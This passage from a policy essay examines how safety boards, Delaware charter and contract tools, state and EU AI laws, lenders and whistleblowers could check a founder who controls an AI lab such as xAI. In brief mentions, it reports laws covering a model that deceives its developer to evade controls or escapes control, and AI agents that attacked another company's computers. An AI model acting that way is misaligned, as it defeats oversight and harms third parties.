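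**The board needs a budget that the founder cannot cut off.** Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance, so it cannot withdraw the money after a ruling it dislikes. Anthropic has proposed a weaker rule for evaluators. Its draft federal bill would let labs pay them as long as payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would stop a lab from refusing to pay for an unfavorable report, but the lab could still hire a friendlier evaluator next time. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would require a federal watchdog to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the labs, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

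**Protection from amendment.** Schuett and colleagues mention a contract that lets the company's directors override a safety board decision with a majority as large as the one that passed it. This might be a reasonable compromise at an ordinary company, but a founder who chooses most of the directors could use it to reverse any veto. An override would therefore have to require approval from people the founder did not choose.

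The safety board itself should have the right to go to court to enforce the company's internal rules, either as a party to a contract or as a shareholder. The public generally cannot sue over these rules, and shareholders may lack the information or the minimum stake needed to do so.

### Committees, charters and special shares

A board committee is the easiest tool to create. Directors can set one up by resolution and give it a veto, but they can usually abolish it the same way.

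A charter provision is harder to remove. Delaware law allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people, so the charter could require a safety board's approval for certain releases. Changing this would take an amendment proposed by the directors and approved by holders of a majority of the votes. The charter could set a higher threshold, such as 80% of the votes, and Delaware law would then require the same 80% to remove that threshold, so a founder with 60% would need support from other shareholders.

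The company could also create a separate class of shares and give one share to a trust. The charter can let this class elect directors, give one of those directors extra votes on safety, or require the class's consent before a release. Delaware law gives the holders of a class a separate vote on any amendment that would harm the special rights of their shares. A veto over releases is therefore much harder to remove if it is a right attached to the trust's share than if it is a general clause in the charter. Anthropic's trust already holds a special share, but its main power is to choose directors.

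A company can also make a binding promise to a public authority, as OpenAI did to California's attorney general. The founder cannot use shareholder votes to cancel that promise. But officials may be slow to enforce it, and their successors may agree to weaken it.

### Section 122(18) and the *Moelis* case

A safety board could instead sign a contract with the company. Until recently, it was unclear how much power a Delaware company could give away by contract.

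The doubt arose from a contract that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company more power over its board. When the company went public in 2014, Ken Moelis held 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). The company also signed an agreement that required the board to get his approval before taking various actions. A pension fund sued in 2023, arguing that the agreement interfered with the board's right to manage the company under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate code, as DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026) explains. The Court of Chancery agreed in February 2024.

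Delaware's legislature responded that year by adding section 122(18), which lets a board give shareholders contractual rights of this kind, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*. On 20 January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had waited too long to sue. Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro's *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate* (2026) explains that the court considered the terms voidable rather than void, so a shareholder could lose the right to challenge them by waiting. The court did not decide whether the terms were valid or address the substance of the new section, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026).

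The same tool could restrain a founder. Section 122(18) lets a company promise a current or prospective shareholder that it will not take specified actions without the consent of a person or body named in the contract. A safety trust could qualify as that shareholder by buying one share.

The weakness is that a company does not have to honour a contract term that conflicts with its charter, so a founder who controls charter amendments might create a conflict on purpose. The company could promise in the contract not to propose such an amendment, but it is unclear whether a court would enforce that promise against a later board.

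### A founder who wants to release in ten days

Neither Schuett and colleagues nor Rosenbacke and colleagues test their designs against a founder who holds a majority of the votes. The following example does so for a hypothetical Delaware company. It applies the state's general rules, and a court might disagree on some points.

The founder is chief executive and holds special shares that elect 51% of the directors, or five out of nine. The founder also holds 60% of all votes, enough to pass any ordinary charter amendment the directors propose. A late test suggests that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. With the release ten days away, the safety board refuses to approve it.

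| Where the veto comes from | The founder's best way around it | Does it last ten days? | Does it last a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee | The five directors abolish the committee | No | No |
| An ordinary charter provision | The five directors propose an amendment and the founder votes for it | Probably, if the company is listed | No |
| A special share held by a trust | Merge the company, or move the model to another one | Yes, if the share's terms cover both | Yes, on the same condition |
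| A contract with the trust | Break the contract, or amend the charter to contradict it | Only if a court orders the company to comply | Uncertain |
| An undertaking to a regulator | Persuade the regulator to waive it | Yes, if the regulator is ready to go to court | It depends on who runs the agency |

A federal notice rule strengthens the charter provision at listed companies. When a founder approves an amendment in writing without a meeting, the company must generally inform its other shareholders at least 20 days before the change takes effect. This delay would make the founder miss the launch date and give staff time to repeat the test or take their concerns elsewhere. At a private company, where the rule generally does not apply, the founder and five directors could amend the charter in an afternoon.

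The special share is the strongest of the company's own tools, but only if its terms cover mergers. Otherwise, the founder could merge the company into a shell company whose charter has no such share. Delaware law does not automatically give a class of shares a separate vote on a merger that removes its rights. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred shareholders got a vote because the terms of their shares covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The trust's share would need similar wording, and should also cover reincorporation in another state.

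A founder with several companies could also avoid needing the trust's consent by having the lab license the model to their social network company, which would release it under its own name. The trust's consent should therefore also be required for transfers and licences of the model. The founder could still hire the lab's researchers for a new company in which the trust would own nothing. Only a personal promise from the founder, covering every company they control, would address that.

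The trust could hold its special share in xAI, the subsidiary, instead of in SpaceX. SpaceX's board could arrange this without changing SpaceX's charter, and Musk's votes in SpaceX would not let him cancel the trust's rights in xAI. He could still try to move Grok's development into SpaceX, so the share's terms would need to block that too.

Schuett and colleagues note that a company that ignores an external board faces, at worst, legal liability for breaking the contract. If a court awarded only damages, they might be tiny, because a dangerous release would harm the public but cost the trust almost nothing. The contract should therefore say that the trust can ask a judge to block the release. It could also fix a large payment for a breach in advance, but courts often refuse to enforce a sum meant purely as punishment.

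A founder might also break the rules and release the model overnight. If users can download it, no court can get it back. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest "two keys" for decisions that nobody can undo. In an AI lab, the release system could require a code from the safety board's staff as well as one from management. The founder would then have to get engineers to bypass the system, and the engineers would know they were breaking the rules.

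### What to borrow from special committees

The special committees that negotiate with a controlling shareholder have some of the features a safety board needs, most importantly independent members who can refuse. A founder could also promise, before anyone knows the test results, not to go ahead without the board's approval. Ronald Perelman made a similar promise in *M&F Worldwide*.

A safety board would need to be permanent, with staff who follow a model from the start of training. A special committee, which a company forms for one deal and then disbands, would not be enough because a lab makes safety decisions every week. A harmless-looking choice about training data in March may determine what a model can do in October. A committee that first meets when the model is finished will have to rely on tests that management chose months earlier.

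A founder who accepts a safety board also gets no legal benefit comparable to the court protection that a special committee brings, and has a financial reason to hurry. A lab that waits a month may lose customers to a rival, whereas two merging companies usually carry on as before if their committee takes an extra month.

### Objections

An independent board will have trouble finding members who understand the technology, because most people who can judge an advanced model work for a lab, used to work for one or may want to. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the supervisors they propose would depend partly on the labs' expertise, and suggest a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor and the labs. The board can also hire technical staff and commission its own tests. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned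 that plans for severe-risk tests and outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. The founder lacks those methods too, and has a strong financial reason to interpret unclear results as good news.

A safety board that meets only four times a year would be too slow in an emergency. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board cannot respond to emergencies if it can meet only when the company asks, and that strict voting rules make it likely to do nothing. A better design would let one on-call member order a short stop, which would lapse unless the other members extended it. Even that is too slow when an AI agent is already attacking another company's computers, so the lab also needs automatic monitors. The board has more time to consider a release, which the company knows about weeks in advance.

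A board whose members the founder cannot dismiss might answer to nobody. The members might block a useful medical model for bad reasons and keep their seats. This is a real drawback of independence, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that "there is no last checker, only the next one". Fixed terms, published reasons and a fast appeal would limit the damage. Giving the board only the power to stop things would also help, because a bad decision could then lose the company a great deal of money but could not force a dangerous model onto the public.

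**The board will give the founder cover.** A founder could choose agreeable members, get their approval and tell critics that independent experts had checked the model. Staff may also test less carefully if they expect the board to catch mistakes, as Schuett and colleagues point out. A board with real powers can still be too timid to use them fully. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

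Members can resist by making disagreements public. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the Taser maker announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish how many decisions changed after someone objected. If a board approves twenty models in a row without requesting a change, the models may have needed none, but outsiders would have reason to question whether the board has any influence. The risk that a board exists mainly for show is the most serious of the four objections, because such a board could persuade regulators to leave the lab alone.

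### Why a founder might agree

Some founders may want protection against their own successors. Musk can pass his ten-vote SpaceX shares to his family, so someone he has never worked with could one day control xAI. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that safety should not depend on which chief executive is in charge. A founder who trusts only their own judgment has a selfish reason to agree, at least for the time after they leave.

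Fear of competitors is a bigger obstacle, since a lab that accepts a veto alone may fall behind one that does not. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs sign in advance, but that the power to stop training and releases take effect only once enough others have joined. Dario Amodei has asked for rules that would apply to everyone, including outside tests and a government agency that could block models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Musk replied that "Dario is right", but this did not commit xAI to anything.

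Investors have the most influence before they invest. A group funding a private lab could insist on a trust with a special share, just as venture capitalists often insist on a veto over a sale. SpaceX's public investors have already bought their shares, so they are too late for this. They could have another chance if the company needed to raise a large sum, but they would have to be willing to refuse to invest.

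Regulators can bargain when a company needs something from them, as two attorneys general did over OpenAI's restructuring. The states suing xAI over Grok's sexualised images could ask for a safety board as part of a settlement. Boeing's settlement with its shareholders similarly required the company to have directors with safety expertise. If a court turned the agreement into an order, Musk could not cancel it by replacing directors.

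Lawmakers could also copy the bargain that makes special committees attractive, by giving directors more protection from oversight claims if an independent safety board had approved a release. This would give founders a reason to accept such a board, but it would also reward them for finding a compliant one. The protection should therefore depend on who appointed the members and what information they saw, and a court should be able to check both.

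SpaceX is one of six companies that signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, each must also set up an independent committee to review whether the company is keeping its promises, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The accord is not binding, and it has no penalties for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The reported terms do not mention a power to delay a model or say who will choose the committee's members. If Musk chooses them and can replace them, the committee may find problems at xAI, but it will depend on him to fix them.

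## Checks from governments, lenders, customers and staff

A controlling founder can replace directors, but not a state attorney general, a bank or a large customer. Governments have the strongest powers. The European Union can order a model off its market. Three American states can fine a lab that breaks its own safety policy, but none of their AI safety laws lets officials stop a release.

### Three state laws

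California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

The table is based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text predates the signed version, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same penalties and audits in the final act.

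| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

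California and New York considered stricter rules than they adopted. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to set up safety governance before training a model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A draft of SB 53 required yearly audits from 2030, but the final law does not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped audits and whistleblower protections from its law. The state also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

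### How the laws treat a lab inside a larger company

The $500 million threshold includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controller. A founder therefore could not avoid the heavier duties by training the next model in a small new company if they controlled both businesses. xAI passes the threshold even without counting affiliates, since SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025.

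New York also requires large developers to register and identify their owners. A developer with a private parent company must list everyone with an interest of 5% or more, but one with a publicly traded parent need only list those with 50% or more. Musk owns about 46% of SpaceX, so if "interest" means an economic stake, xAI would not have to name him, even though he has about 82% of the votes. The Illinois text has the same rule. This matters little in Musk's case because SpaceX's securities filings already describe his control, but the rule does not distinguish between owning a company and controlling it.

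### What the states learn before a release

A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model. No such law was in force when xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025. The same omission today could cost it up to $1 million in California. But a lab can wait until launch day to publish its report, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

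Every three months, large developers must normally send California and New York a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. State officials could therefore learn about a dangerous model before its release, but neither law gives them the power to stop the release.

The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Grok's sexualised images, the best-documented failure at xAI, fall outside this definition, although the company faces investigations and lawsuits under other laws.

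A lab generally has to report an incident only if it has already hurt someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a lab's AI agents attacked another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but injured nobody, the lab's duty to report would probably depend on this exception.

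A founder can also change the standard the company has to meet. The laws require a lab to follow its own framework, but the lab can amend the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. xAI removed its numerical limits in June 2026, so California can no longer fine it for exceeding them.

Illinois's audits should make it harder for labs to ignore their frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Under the Illinois text, the auditor can have no financial interest in the lab, and its pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also assess whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. At xAI, this assessment could show whether anyone besides Musk has a say in releases, which the company's policy does not make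 clear. But the lab hires the auditor, and the audit checks whether the lab followed its rules without judging the rules themselves.

### Fines compared with revenue

Revenue from SpaceX's AI segment averaged about $365,000 an hour in 2025. At that rate, the segment would bring in enough to cover a $1 million fine in under three hours and a $3 million fine in just over eight. The larger fine is about 0.1% of the segment's annual revenue and an even smaller share of SpaceX's total revenue, which includes rockets and satellites.

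A state could bring several violations together, but California would have to prove 32, and New York about a dozen, for the penalties to reach $32 million, or 1% of the AI segment's revenue. Only a state's attorney general can seek these penalties. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, while California lets safety staff sue over retaliation.

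A small fine can still matter, because proof that a lab broke the law would help shareholders bring an oversight claim if they own enough stock to sue.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act sets larger fines and lets officials act before an accident. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model within the EU.

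Under the EU AI Act, developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. The Commission can therefore find out about a model during training, though the developer does not need its approval to release the model.

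The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent of the AI segment's 2025 revenue would be $96 million. The limit would be higher if SpaceX's sales as the parent company also counted, but the Act does not spell out whether they do. Anthropic pays SpaceX more than $96 million for three days of computing at the full contract rate, so an order to withdraw Grok from 27 countries would probably worry Musk more than the fine.

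Musk could avoid such an order by not offering a model in Europe, but a model released only in America could still help someone attack a European city. xAI has accepted some European oversight. In 2025 it signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

### Federal bills and the White House accord

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

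- **The FRONTIER Act** relies on independent organisations to verify what labs do. It sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require a lab to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It also relies on independent verifiers.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies used or released them.

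The SAFE AI Act would apply to the earliest decisions in AI development. Its regulator could limit how fast a lab's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. Evaluators would also see test results directly, so a founder could not hide a failure by controlling what managers report.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, so the company that caused an accident would bear some of its cost. For a lab like xAI, the effect would depend largely on whether victims could claim against the parent company, since a subsidiary may not have enough money to pay.

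The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until July 2028. The bill has only one Republican backer, and Congress has been slow to vote on AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

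Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. An informal approval system may stop some releases, but a lab cannot easily challenge an unfair refusal, and the public cannot easily tell when officials have been lenient with a founder they like.

For now, the White House relies mainly on the labs' consent. Musk signed the September accord. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord suggested that Congress might later turn its steps into law. Each company has agreed to form a team by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to adopt minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January, but Stan points out that the outside auditors have no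 deadline to finish their work.

### What listed companies must tell investors

Securities rules are good at exposing deals between a founder's companies. A listed American company must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director, executive officer, large shareholder or a close relative of one has a material interest. It must give the amount and describe how it reviews such deals. Without these rules, the public might not know the size of xAI's equipment leases with Valor. But companies usually disclose a deal after agreeing to it, and disclosure gives investors no right to cancel it.

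Companies must also describe the main risks to an investment, which for an AI lab can include lawsuits, new regulation and harmful uses of its models. The standard is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. A company might not have to disclose that its model failed a weapons-related safety test if it expected no financial damage.

Companies can often legally withhold important information from investors. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an omission violates the main rule against misleading investors only if it makes one of the company's statements misleading. A lab that says nothing about a failed test therefore takes less legal risk than one that tells investors all its models passed. State AI laws partly correct this by requiring labs to publish test summaries.

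SpaceX told investors that it would be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which means that one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. It said it intended to use the exemptions for such companies, which do not need a majority of independent directors, an independent pay committee, or independent control over board nominations. They must still have an independent audit committee. Tesla cannot use these exemptions because Musk has only about a fifth of its votes.

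Losing the exemption would do little to improve safety at SpaceX. Nasdaq would require more independent directors, but Musk would still elect them, and no listing rule requires a committee on AI safety.

### Lenders, insurers and customers

Loan conditions, called covenants, commonly limit further borrowing, restrict asset sales and require regular financial reports. If the borrower breaks one, the lender may be able to demand early repayment. A bank could also use a covenant to require an independent safety test before every major release, and a founder could not use shareholder votes to remove it.

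A bank mainly wants repayment. If a risky model would bring in more revenue, the bank may prefer a quick release, especially when the borrower's other businesses can cover the debt. Its influence also ends when the borrower repays. The $20 billion that banks lent SpaceX in early 2026 was a short-term bridge loan, so any safety condition in it would have been temporary.

An insurer has more reason to care about accidents, because it pays for them. It can inspect a lab, charge more for poor safeguards or refuse cover. But some insurers would rather avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that companies including Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. An exclusion leaves the lab to bear its own losses, but it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the lab. Even an insurer that covers AI cares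 only about losses up to the policy's limit, just as shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth.

Large customers and investors can ask for a say in releases. Microsoft had a say through its joint safety board with OpenAI, but it bypassed that board when it tested GPT-4 in India. A partner that makes money from a model may be as eager as the lab to release it.

Anthropic has influence over xAI as a customer, because it can cancel its computing contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. It could threaten to cancel unless xAI tested Grok properly. But Anthropic needs the computers, and demanding that a rival delay its product for testing could raise antitrust problems.

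A government customer can push an AI lab toward more or fewer restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic lost business by refusing to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a large federal contractor like SpaceX might be able to negotiate its way out of part of the law if a federal agency agreed.

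### Whistleblowers, resignations and public letters

Employees can warn people outside a lab before a release. SB 53 protects those who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues.

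Large developers must let safety staff report anonymously and must pass these reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. A warning about Musk could therefore reach SpaceX's other directors without going through him, and they would find it harder to claim later that they had not been told.

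SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Former employees said xAI's safety team had two or three people, so the law might cover few of the company's employees. Engineers it does not cover must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and may not cover a complaint about a model that is dangerous but legal. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who takes concerns to a newspaper.

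Public protest has sometimes changed what a founder-controlled company does. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, even though its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held most of the votes at its parent company. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

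After criticism in May 2024, OpenAI ended a rule under which departing employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The next month, current and former staff published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", arguing that labs had financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could not overcome them. The California committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with this letter. The governor vetoed the bill, but SB 53 included whistleblower protections the following year.

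The departures from xAI in early 2026 had no such visible effect. The people who led its safety work did not publicly explain why they left, so legislators and investors had little to act on. A resignation can also make a lab less safe, because the founder can replace a critic with someone more agreeable. Resignation works better as a check when many people who are hard to replace threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. But they were trying to bring back a chief executive, and employees who own shares may be just as united against a costly delay.

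### Does regulation make ownership unimportant?

If the government set and enforced safety standards, it might not matter who owned a lab. Passengers don't usually check who controls an airline, because regulators decide whether its aircraft may fly. A lab whose founder holds 82% of the votes would have to meet the same standards as one with a million small shareholders. The standards would also protect people who own no shares, which company law mostly fails to do.

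Current state laws in the US let each lab write its own framework, so whoever controls the lab also influences the standard that the state enforces. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the standards, so the founder's views would matter much less.

Regulators would still need accurate information. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do. They wanted mandatory independent audits because companies choose what to reveal when disclosure is voluntary.

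Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a strong regulator can miss a serious safety problem. The Federal Aviation Administration had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about software later involved in two fatal crashes. Boeing had dispersed ownership and no controlling founder, but that did not make it honest with the agency.

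A controlling founder can influence what the lab tests, what it reports and whether a critic keeps their job. Government evaluators inside the lab would reduce that influence by running tests themselves, but they would still need the lab's engineers to tell them which models exist and what those models can do.
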